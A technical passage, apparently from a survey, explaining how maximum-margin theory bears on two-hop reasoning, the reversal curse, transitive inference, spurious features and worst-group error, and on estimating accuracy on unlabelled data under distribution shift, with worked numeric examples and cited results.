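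On the test question, the correct city scores 1 and the next-highest answers, the writer and the other cities, each score 0.5, so the model answers correctly.

The second table gives rows that meet the constraints when training has no identity examples, for $n = 10$.

| Without identity examples | Writer $b_i$ | Other writers | City $c_i$ | Other cities | Margin $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for $a_i$ | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | |
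| Row for $b_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | |
| Row for $r_1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | |
| Row for $r_2$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Training: $a_i + r_1 \to b_i$ | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 1 |
| Training: $b_i + r_2 \to c_i$ | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 1 |
| **Test: $a_i + r_1 + r_2 \to c_i$** | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | **−0.9** |

The two relation rows cancel, leaving only the novel's row. The model therefore answers with the writer, and the correct city scores 0.9 lower. For general $n$ the margin is $-(1 - 1/n)$. Ruling out writers as answers would not help, because all ten cities have the same score.

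### Why the identity examples matter

The identity examples force the row for $r_2$ to favour cities strongly. $b_i$ alone must put the writer at least 1 above the city, and $b_i + r_2$ must put the city at least 1 above the writer, so the row for $r_2$ must favour the city over the writer by at least 2. In the first table, $a_i + r_1$ favours the writer by 1.5, so adding $r_2$ puts the city ahead by 0.5. Without identity examples, the writer's row can favour the city by itself, so the row for $r_2$ doesn't need to favour cities much. In the second table, the row for $r_2$ favours cities by only 0.1.

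The preference for the right city over the other cities comes from the nuclear norm. As with the withheld implications in the previous section, the problem largely reduces to a small matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ g & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are the inputs (the novel and the writer), and the rows are the kinds of answer (writers and cities). Each entry is the margin by which the input scores its matching answer above others of the same kind. With the writer as input, the right city must score 1 above other cities, and identity examples require the writer to score another 1 above that city, which accounts for the 2. Raising the scores of all writers for that input could replace part of the 2, but would itself add to the nuclear norm. No training question fixes $g$, the novel's margin for its own city. The nuclear norm is 2.83 at $g = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2.5 at $g =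 0.5$, where the two rows become proportional and the matrix has rank one.

Without identity examples, the top-right entry is free as well. The norm of the small matrix is at least 2, the sum of its diagonal entries, and equals 2 when both free entries are zero, so linking the novel to its city cannot reduce it further. A positive $g$ would also raise the city's score on the question about the novel's author, and the model would need larger weights elsewhere to restore the gap.

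Solving the full problem for large $n$ gives values close to those in the tables. With identity examples, the margin on two-hop questions approaches $\sqrt{1 - 1/\sqrt{2}}$, or about 0.54. Without them, the margin is $-n/(n+1)$, or about −0.91 for $n = 10$.

### What the training margin misses

The maximum-margin problem scales every solution so that its smallest training margin is 1. As with the withheld implications, this margin therefore cannot distinguish the two models. It is 1 in both tables, but one model answers every two-hop question correctly and the other answers none.

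Normalising by weight size makes the prediction worse. Identity examples add constraints, which can never lower the minimum norm. For large $n$, the norm is about $2.5n$ with identity examples and $2n$ without them, so the model trained without them, which fails, has a normalised training margin about a quarter larger. A rule that prefers the larger normalised margin would therefore choose the wrong model, although the two models had different training sets and training-margin bounds are meant for comparisons on one distribution.

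### What the theorems assume

The theorems cover data with a single first-hop relation, so each novel has only one bridge. The positive result also requires a large $n$, but the proof gives no specific threshold.

The proofs of both theorems average a solution over all ways of relabelling the triples, which produces a symmetric solution like those in the tables. To conclude that *every* solution has this form, Lin and colleagues assume a uniqueness condition, that no solution of another form has logits that sum to zero for each input token. Like Huang and colleagues' result for two matrices, the theorems describe the global optimum, which gradient descent may not reach.

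The published proof of the negative result contains a small error, but the result still holds. The proof omits the requirement that the writer outscore cities belonging to *other* novels, so one of its comparison solutions falls short of a training constraint by $1/(n-1)$. The value of $-n/(n+1)$ above comes from solving the problem with that requirement included.

Experiments support the mechanism as well as the outcome. In trained one-layer models, the writer's row had high scores for both the writer and the matching city, and the novel's row had a raised score for that city. The logits of a standard GPT-2 showed a similar structure. When Lin and colleagues kept the identity examples for only some of the bridges and removed or corrupted the rest, accuracy on two-hop questions closely followed the share they kept.

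### A proof without margins

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by following gradient descent through a finite number of updates, rather than by using the maximum-margin problem. It studies a one-block model with trainable attention. The attention and value matrices are trained first, then a final layer that turns features into logits. The paper's identity examples have their own relation token, $r_3$, and take the form $b_i + r_3 \to b_i$.

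The novel and the writer both appear in questions whose answer is the writer, so the first stage of training gives them features that point in nearly the same direction. When the final layer learns in the second stage to produce the city from the writer's features, it also produces the city from the novel's features. Without identity examples, the two directions stay nearly perpendicular, and what the final layer learns about the writer does not transfer to the novel.

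Xu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, training with identity examples makes the training loss very small and brings the error on the test questions to zero within a bounded number of steps. Without identity examples, the training loss also becomes small, but the error stays at $1 - 1/n$, the level of random guessing among $n$ answers.

They also ran both versions:

| Model | Identity examples | Training loss | Cosine similarity of $a_i$ and $b_i$ | Success on test questions |
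|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | yes | 0.075 | 0.91 | 100% |
| One-layer | no | 0.068 | 0.006 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | yes | 0.095 | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.102 | 0.016 | 0% |

The training losses are close in each pair, and the one-layer model that fails has the lower loss. Feature similarity predicts success much better than training loss does.

The two proofs agree only indirectly, because their test questions differ. Xu and colleagues use the question $a_i + r_2$, which leaves out the first relation, like asking for the novel's birthplace without mentioning its author. In the numerical case above, the margins on this shorter question are 0.5 with identity examples and −0.8 without them, so their signs match those for the full question. This match in one example does not show that either theorem implies the other.

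The finite-time proof requires the first-hop and identity examples to appear many times for each second-hop example. Equal frequencies were enough in experiments on a closely related analogy task, in which two entities share a known property and the model has to transfer a further property from one to the other. The two-hop task is a special case in which the bridge itself is one of the entities. Xu and colleagues suggest that the maximum-margin theory could explain why equal frequencies were enough, in the limit of endless training. Their work also covers the order of training, which the maximum-margin theorem does not, because it is about one fixed training set. When a GPT-2 model learned the shared property first and the further property later, it transferred the further property in 100% of cases. When it learned only at the end that the second entity shares the property, it did so in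 0.7% of cases, even though its training loss was lower (0.0085 compared with 0.0845).

### Reversed facts

A language model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often cannot answer "Who is Bob's wife?", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* uses the maximum-margin problem to predict when this happens. The training data pair each $a_i$ with a $b_i$ under a forward relation, and at test time the model must predict $a_i$ from $b_i$ and the reverse relation.

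With forward facts alone, the gap between the correct $a_i$ and every other $a_j$ is exactly 0, because the model has never had $b_i$ as an input and nothing in the row for $b_i$ favours one partner over another. With identity examples for both members of each pair, every gap is positive, because a low nuclear norm again favours a positive value in the empty cell of a small matrix. Training fixes positive preferences from $a_i$ to $b_i$, from $a_i$ to itself and from $b_i$ to itself, and the empty cell is the preference from $b_i$ to $a_i$.

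The failure is milder than in the two-hop case, where the model confidently gives the bridge. Here the wrong partners only tie with the right one, so the margin is zero rather than strongly negative.

The relation tokens' input vectors do not change during training, and the proof chooses convenient values for them. The vector for the reverse relation is the exact negative of the forward one, and the vector for the identity relation is zero. The paper justifies using the negative on the grounds that trained word vectors tend to represent relations as directions. A real model need not represent the reverse relation this way, so the theorem partly assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband".

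An experiment with a one-layer model and ten pairs matched the prediction. It used ordinary gradient descent on the full training set, the method the theorem covers. Without identity examples, the ranking of correct answers stayed near its initial level. With them, the model answered all the reverse questions correctly, and its weights had the predicted pattern.

The results for a pretrained language model fit the theorem less well. The same paper fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 randomly matched couples. After training on forward facts alone, the model answered almost no reverse questions correctly. Adding identity sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, although this is the most direct translation of the theorem. By the end of training, the model answered questions like "The wife of Bob is?" by copying the name, "Bob", about 60% of the time.

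Accuracy rose to nearly 50% only after a change of wording. The new training set contained "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" six times for each couple, along with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". This version of the task matches the withheld implications that Huang and colleagues studied. "Alice's husband" corresponds to the person with complete training data, with "name" as the fact and "wife" as the implication. "Bob" corresponds to the person whose implication is missing.

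The two wordings are equivalent in the simple model, so the theorem cannot explain why only one of them worked. It also does not explain the effect of name length. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but about 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also varied with weight decay. It was 12% at a decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45, which is at least consistent with a role for the nuclear norm.

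### Longer chains in one order

In transitive inference, a model learns relations between nearby items in a sequence and then judges pairs that are further apart. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) arrange symbols in $B$ separate branches, each a chain of $D$ symbols. The model must decide whether one symbol leads to another. The answer is yes if the first comes earlier on the same branch, and no if the two are on different branches. The model trains on pairs up to $k$ positions apart and is tested on longer distances. In one version, a one-layer transformer answers directly from the two symbols.

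Tong and colleagues use the maximum-margin solution to predict how this model fails. Each hidden unit either raises or lowers the score for "yes", and each gives every symbol a positive or negative weight. If all the weights have the same size, a unit is active only when both symbols have positive weights. Let $\mu_m$ be the share of positive symbols in branch $m$. With long chains and many branches, a unit is active on an average of $\mu_m^2$ of the pairs from the same branch, and on the square of the average $\mu_m$ for pairs from different branches. The difference between these two rates is

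$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_m \mu_m^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_m \mu_m\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of $\mu_m$ across branches. For units that raise the score, the margin is largest when this variance is as large as possible, so half the branches are entirely positive and half entirely negative. For units that lower the score, it is largest when the variance is zero, so every branch has the same share of positive symbols. The weights of trained models showed this pattern.

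The units that lower the score cause the errors. They need some positive symbols in every branch to reject pairs from different branches. Training discourages their activity on connected pairs up to $k$ apart, so their positive symbols within a branch tend to be more than $k$ positions apart. At test distances, both symbols of a connected pair can be positive, and the unit then wrongly pushes the answer towards "no". In an experiment with 50 branches of ten symbols, 100 models trained on distances up to five answered "no" for almost all connected pairs at longer distances.

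Tong and colleagues also estimated how fast accuracy falls as branches are added. More branches give each symbol more possible partners in "no" examples, so they conjecture that these examples push the score down in proportion to $B$. If the spread of the scores stays the same, the probability that a connected pair gets a positive score falls roughly as $1/B^2$. Measured accuracy fell at close to this rate, particularly at long distances. The estimate is rough, and the analysis behind it maximises the average margin over the training examples instead of the smallest one.

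The second version of the model receives a reasoning trace before it answers, which lists all the symbols on the second symbol's branch. The model has no information about token positions, so the order of its input does not matter, apart from the last token. Swapping the second symbol with one closer to the first turns any test input into a training input with the same symbols and the same correct answer. The two inputs therefore have the same margin, so for this version the training margin does predict the margin on longer questions, and perfect training accuracy implies perfect accuracy at every distance.

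This guarantee applies only to the final answer after a correct and complete trace. Tong and colleagues also fine-tuned large language models to judge logical statements, using proofs as the traces. They do not claim that the simple theory fully explains the results. On statements about fitting pigeons into holes, which can need very long proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model was 83.4% accurate when it answered directly and 36.6% when it wrote a proof first. It never reached an answer in 49.4% of the attempts with a proof.

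## When the largest margin comes from a misleading feature

A model with a larger training margin can also perform worse on shifted inputs. Training that maximises the margin uses every feature that helps separate the training examples, and relies most on those that separate them by the greatest distance. If such a feature is spurious, the model with the largest margin can fail after a shift that a model with a smaller margin would withstand.

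Two features, the first reliable and the second spurious, are enough to show this. Suppose every training input in class $y = 1$ is $(1, 2)$, and every one in class $y = -1$ is $(-1, -2)$. With two classes, a single score $w \cdot x$ can represent the gap between the logits. The classifier answers 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin is $y(w \cdot x)$, which equals $w_1 + 2w_2$ on every training input.

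| Classifier | Weights | Training margin | Geometric margin | Margin after the second feature flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin solution | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 2.24 | −0.6 |
| Reliable feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest weights with a margin of 1 are (0.2, 0.4). They place the training inputs more than twice as far from the boundary as the weights (1, 0) do. When the shift turns the inputs into $y(1, -2)$, the classifier with weights (0.2, 0.4) gets every one wrong, while the one with weights (1, 0) still gets them all right.

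The training data do not show which feature is reliable. If the first feature had flipped instead, the maximum-margin solution would have had a margin of 0.6 and classified the shifted inputs correctly. The outcome depends on the features' relative scale. For training inputs $y(1, B)$, the margin after the second feature flips is $(1 - B^2)/(1 + B^2)$, which is negative whenever $B$ is above 1. Recording the spurious feature in a different unit could therefore reverse the result.

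### Exceptions in the training data

Real training sets usually contain some examples that contradict the spurious feature, such as a few cows on beaches. In the example above, one exception per class would reduce the spurious feature's weight to zero. An input $y(1, -2)$ requires $w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$, and the ordinary inputs require $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$. Adding the two gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are (1, 0), however many ordinary examples there are. But image classifiers rely on backgrounds even when their training sets contain exceptions.

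Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, looked for an explanation that holds even in easy tasks, where the reliable features always determine the label and their distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and, within each class, is independent of the reliable features.

Their explanation begins with an observation about the size of the weights. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits, using random features computed from each image, and found that the weights grew with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples, but they leave the reason open. The classifier then has two ways to fit the data:

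- It can use the reliable features for every example, which takes large weights.
- It can use the spurious feature for the majority and the reliable features to fit the few exceptions, which takes much smaller weights.

The maximum-margin solution favours the second. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in the required weights a geometric skew.

A small change to the two-feature example reproduces this problem. Suppose the ordinary inputs are still $y(1, 2)$, but the only exceptions are unusually clear cases, $y(5, -2)$. Using the reliable feature alone, a margin of 1 requires a weight of only 0.2 on the exceptions, but a weight of 1 on the full dataset. Because the exceptions are so easy to fit, the maximum-margin solution still uses the spurious feature. It is (1/3, 1/3), which has a margin of exactly 1 on both kinds of input but a margin of −1/3 on $y(1, -2)$, an ordinary input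 whose second feature has flipped.

The theorem that Nagarajan and colleagues prove links the strength of this effect to a ratio $r$. It is the length of the smallest weights that fit the exceptions using only reliable features, divided by the length of those that fit all the examples in the same way. If the spurious feature is always 1 or −1, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

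$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1,$$

apart from small corrections and some conditions in the full version. If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the feature then lowers the margin by at least 1.2 on examples where it used to agree with the label, so those with a training margin of 1 end up on the wrong side. When $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. For $r$ above 1/4 the lower bound is negative and gives no information.

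In the digit task, the classifier had to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the spurious feature contradicted the label on every test input. Accuracy fell steadily as the correlation in training rose. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained residual networks on altered photographs:

- They added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, and in half of the training images its colour matched the class. Accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more when the correlation disappeared.
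- They tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more when all the test images were green.
- They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made it brighter in testing. Accuracy fell by roughly 27% or more.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the geometric argument is only an analogy for these networks. In the last two cases, the visible change had no correlation with the class. For the cats and dogs, Nagarajan and colleagues trace the failure to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

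They also found a failure that occurs because gradient descent converges slowly, not because of the maximum-margin solution. Suppose each input has a reliable feature and a spurious one, both equal to 1 or −1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. The maximum-margin solution ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly. Under an exponential loss, their formulas give a spurious weight that is 17% of the reliable one at time 1,000 and still 8% at time one million. The classifier gets all four kinds of input right, but at time 1,000 it would misclassify inputs whose spurious feature was six times stronger and contradicted the label.

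An experiment to isolate this second effect used two training sets. In the first, every image appeared once with each value of the spurious feature. The second repeated the majority examples until they outnumbered the exceptions by ten to one. Repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin solution, but networks trained on the second set relied more on the spurious feature.

### Larger models and the worst group

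In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens as models grow large enough to fit every training example. They grouped the examples by label and spurious feature, and recorded the error of the worst-performing group. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, among which blond men were rare. The Waterbirds task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images where most birds appeared against a matching background. The researchers gave examples from the small groups extra weight in the training loss.

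| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training examples | 0% | rises above 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models had a positive margin on every training example, including the blond men, and a lower average test error. Only the breakdown by group showed that they did worse on some inputs.

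Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has one reliable feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The noise differs from example to example, so the model can use it to memorise individual examples. The reliable feature is noisy, and a model that relies on it has to memorise a constant fraction of the training set. A model that relies on the cleaner spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, which takes smaller weights if they are rare.

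Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group when there are enough noise features and at most one example in 2,001 breaks the spurious correlation. A model without noise features can keep that error below one quarter. The theorem needs further conditions on how noisy each feature is. Its task is also harder than the one Nagarajan and colleagues chose, because the spurious feature adds information that the reliable one lacks.

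The maximum-margin problem may explain why extra weight on small groups did not protect the large models. When a linear model can fit every example, each example needs a margin of at least 1 whatever its weight in the loss, so reweighting doesn't change the solution. Removing majority examples does change the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a group-balanced 3.4% of CelebA, and it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The small network trained on all the data had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

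*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that removing data helps with imbalanced classes whose distributions have tails, such as bell curves, but makes no difference for distributions without tails, such as uniform ones. This fits the geometric argument, since a larger sample from a bell curve tends to contain more extreme examples. The effect of model size may be less regular than the CelebA results suggest. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that model size and class balancing both have "nuanced impacts" on worst-group accuracy in fine-tuned networks.

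### Training for equal margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the preference for large margins is itself the problem. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 features each. One feature always equalled the label. A second, ten times as large, matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier trained on these data fitted every training example, but was less than 40% accurate on the test set even after 50,000 epochs.

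The noise explains why the roughly 100 exceptions did not prevent this. Adding a small multiple of one example's noise to the weights changes that example's score by about 298 times the multiple, but typically changes another example's score by only about 17 times the multiple. The classifier can therefore memorise the exceptions with little effect on its scores for other examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the reliable one if exceptions are few enough, the spurious feature is large enough and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

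As a remedy, they propose training for equal margins. In their task, a classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the reliable feature alone, as long as there are fewer features than examples. The reliable feature achieves equal margins by itself, and the random noise rules out any other solution.

They tested several losses that discourage margins from growing beyond a certain point. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score, $\lambda f(x)^2$, to the cross-entropy loss. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and of Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on likely exceptions. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature.

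| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned with group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Penalty on squared score | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| **Tuned without group labels** | | | |
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Penalty on squared score | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

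The penalty and the other three losses of this kind each beat ordinary training in all six comparisons. However, each result averages only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing. All the methods used Adam, and the standard theorem about gradient descent does not apply to it, so the experiments are better evidence that the remedy works than that the exact explanation is correct.

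A classifier can give every training input the same margin and still rely on the spurious feature. In the example with unusually clear exceptions, the weights (1/3, 1/3) gave every training input a margin of exactly 1, but the classifier failed when the spurious feature flipped. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the reliable feature has the same strength in every example.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, reach a similar conclusion for linear networks. They prove that as the penalty on the squared score becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that results from minimising squared error. That boundary can also depend mainly on the spurious feature. In their model the data form clusters, and if the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the direction of a cluster with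 share $\pi$ of the data receives a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters that follow the spurious feature hold 45% of the data each, and two clusters of exceptions hold 5% each. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the large clusters dominate. With a variance of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.980, and the imbalance hardly matters. Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause. Their theory covers linear networks and clusters whose centres have similar lengths, though small experiments with a two-layer ReLU network agreed with it.

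Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, set larger margins for classes with more varied features. They aim to reduce differences in accuracy between classes, because a standard network can be right on 100% of the test images in one ImageNet class and 16% in another, even though the training classes are balanced. They report better accuracy on hard classes without a loss on easy ones. They do not study spurious features or distribution shift, so their result does not contradict Puli and colleagues, but it is evidence against equal margins as a general goal.

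### Changing the norm or the features

One reply to this criticism is that large margins are harmless in themselves, and the problem is how training measures weight size. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) cites an earlier result that Adam, unlike gradient descent, favours the largest margin relative to the largest single weight.

In the first example, with inputs $y(1, 2)$ and no exceptions, the margin after the flip depends on how we measure the size of the weights. If size means the largest absolute weight, the best solution is (1/3, 1/3) and the margin after the flip is −1/3 instead of −0.6. If size means the sum of the absolute weights, the best solution is (0, 0.5) and the margin is −1. The choice of norm affects how badly the classifier fails, but under all three norms it fails when the spurious feature is larger than the reliable one and succeeds when it is smaller.

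Experiments with optimisers also give mixed results. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam achieved better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI (a set of sentence pairs). It suggests that this is because SGD favours simple features, while Adam learns a richer set.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a preference for the dominant feature can also help. It compares SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on handwritten digits with an added spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but SGD did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature.

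### When the smallest weights follow the right rule

A preference for small weights can also favour the correct rule, as it did in the two-matrix model that filled in withheld facts about people. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this as a general explanation of success on unfamiliar inputs in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. They trained an image generator on circles with four of the eight possible combinations of size, colour and background, and it also produced accurate images of the other four.

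To see why, they replaced the images with 3D points and trained a small network to output its own input. The network was trained near four corners of a cube, and it also gave the right output near the other four. They then trained 111 networks to give the right output near the first four corners and, in nearly all cases, wrong outputs near the other four. The networks that learned wrong outputs had consistently larger weights, measured by the sum of their squares.

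The wrong rules in this comparison needed larger weights than the right one. However, the comparison did not cover every wrong rule, and most of those tested were arbitrary, such as random shifts or a random reassignment of corners. A wrong rule based on a spurious feature, by contrast, needs only small weights.

Ge and colleagues' theorems assume that the true rule is the simplest rule that fits the training distribution. If the true rule is simpler than every alternative by a fixed amount, and training penalises complexity suitably, the extra loss on the new distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ training examples. If other rules can come arbitrarily close in simplicity, the guarantee is weaker and requires rules of nearly equal simplicity to have nearly equal parameters.

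In the first two-feature example the assumption is false. The reliable rule has weights (1, 0), whose squares sum to 1, while the misleading rule has weights (0.2, 0.4), whose squares sum to 0.2. More data of the same kind would only confirm the wrong choice of the misleading rule. Checking the assumption requires knowing the true rule, or at least having some labelled examples from the new distribution.

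### Margins group by group

Where group labels exist, margins on held-out inputs can reveal the problem before any shift occurs. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, accuracy was about 90% on held-out examples that agreed with the spurious feature and about 30% on the exceptions. Overall accuracy would look acceptable, at about 84%, if 90% of examples agreed with the feature, as in training, but it would be about 36% if only 10% did. Separating the margins by group shows that most of those on the exceptions are negative.

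*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss as long as the distribution stays the same, so overall performance on held-out data from the training distribution can favour a model that uses that feature.

Training margins are much less informative, even when computed separately for each group. In the example with clear exceptions, the smallest margin was 1 in both groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on real data in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They trained networks normally, then retrained only the last layer on examples not used in the first stage. For each group, they correlated the smallest margin on these retraining examples with test accuracy. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to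 0.50 on MultiNLI, and −0.14 to 0.06 on CivilComments.

These figures come from three random seeds, and the smallest margin covers only correctly classified examples. In the same experiments, the last layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of training steps, so maximum-margin theory may not fully describe such networks. The balance of groups in the retraining data explained the results better. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when those data were better balanced than the original training set.

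Margins from early in training may be more useful than final ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a model in which every margin starts at zero. If the spurious feature is strong enough, margins in the majority group rise from the first step while those in the minority group initially fall. The sign of an early margin in this model then separates the groups without group labels. Once training has fitted every example, all the margins are positive, so their sign no longer separates the groups.

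## Unlabelled inputs and the gap between the two highest logits

Computing a minimum margin requires the correct label, which is often unavailable once a model is in use. The top-two gap, the highest logit minus the second highest, can be computed from the model's output alone. When the gap is small, a small change in the logits is enough to change the model's answer. If errors occur mostly on inputs with small gaps, the model's answers to those inputs are less trustworthy.

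Researchers use the gap and related measures of confidence for three tasks:

- **Estimating accuracy.** What share of a whole set of unlabelled inputs does the model classify correctly?
- **Abstaining.** Which inputs should the model decline to answer, so that it makes few errors on the rest?
- **Detecting unknown classes.** Which inputs belong to none of the model's $K$ classes?

A score can succeed at one task and fail at another. An estimate of accuracy can be right even if the score barely separates correct answers from wrong ones, because wrong answers with high scores and correct answers with low scores may cancel out. Abstaining requires correct answers to score higher than wrong ones, but the general level of the scores doesn't matter. Abstaining also differs from detecting unknown classes, as Liang and colleagues point out in their work on abstaining. If a model mistakes a cat for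 a dog, a perfect detector of unknown classes accepts the photograph because cats are a known class, but a good rule for abstaining would withhold the answer.

### Estimating accuracy with a threshold

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of the model's highest softmax probabilities. It is correct if the model is calibrated on the new inputs, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers with a probability of 0.8 are right. But the average depends on the scale of the logits, and a network calibrated on in-distribution data rarely stays calibrated when the distribution shifts.

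Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead:

1. Compute a confidence score for labelled held-out inputs from the training distribution.
2. Choose the threshold so that the share of these inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on them.
3. Compute the same score for the new, unlabelled inputs. The share above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

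The confidence score is either the highest softmax probability or the negative entropy, which is high when one class has most of the probability. The same method works with the gap between the two highest logits. For two classes, all three scores rank inputs in the same order and give the same estimate, but with more classes they can disagree.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 familiar images correctly. The threshold is then the score that 900 of the 1,000 images exceed. If 700 of 1,000 new images score above this threshold, the model's estimated accuracy on the new images is 70%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

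| Images | Above, right | Above, wrong | Below, right | Below, wrong | True accuracy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| New, first case | 600 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 70% | 70% |
| New, second case | 500 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 55% | 70% |

The threshold does not separate right answers from wrong ones, even on the familiar images. It only makes the two kinds of mistake equally common there, with 50 wrong answers above it and 50 right answers below. In general,

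$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share above} - \text{share above but wrong} + \text{share below but right}.$$

The method adds the assumption that the last two shares are also equal on the new inputs. If they are, the estimate is correct. In the second case they are 20% and 5%, so the estimate is 15 points too high. Someone without labels would see the same 700 images above the threshold in both cases.

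Garg and colleagues tested the method on corrupted images, newly collected versions of old datasets, new subgroups within known classes, and real-world shifts. Its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. They note that each new distribution has its own correct threshold, so they have shown only by experiment that the old threshold works.

### Why no method works for every shift

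A method that estimates accuracy on unlabelled new inputs uses only the model, labelled in-distribution data and the new inputs themselves. If these are fixed, the estimate is the same whatever the correct labels for the new inputs are, but the true accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of those labels match the model's predictions.

Garg and colleagues show that, for an arbitrary classifier, the available data determine accuracy on the new inputs if and only if they determine the probability of each label for each new input. Those probabilities also give the best possible classifier for the new inputs, so estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier, unless one assumes something about the shift or the model.

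Two standard assumptions can lead to different answers on the same data, so a mild assumption may not be enough, even though real shifts rarely reassign labels at random. Garg and colleagues show this with overlapping bell curves, and a medical example illustrates it with simpler numbers.

Suppose a classifier calls a patient ill if the patient coughs. In the labelled data, half the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones cough. The classifier is therefore right 80% of the time, and 60% of all patients cough. At a new clinic, only 36% cough.

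- Under **label shift**, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before. A coughing rate of 36% then means that 10% of the patients are ill. The classifier is right on 90% of these and on 70% of the healthy patients, so its accuracy is 72%.
- Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change in frequency but each input means the same as before. In the labelled data, 75% of coughing patients were ill and 87.5% of the others were healthy. With 36% coughing, the accuracy is 83%.

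The classifier has become worse under the first assumption and better under the second. No method can give the right figure for both, and counting more coughs would not show which assumption holds. Someone who knows why the clinics differ might be able to tell.

### Overconfidence and position among the logits

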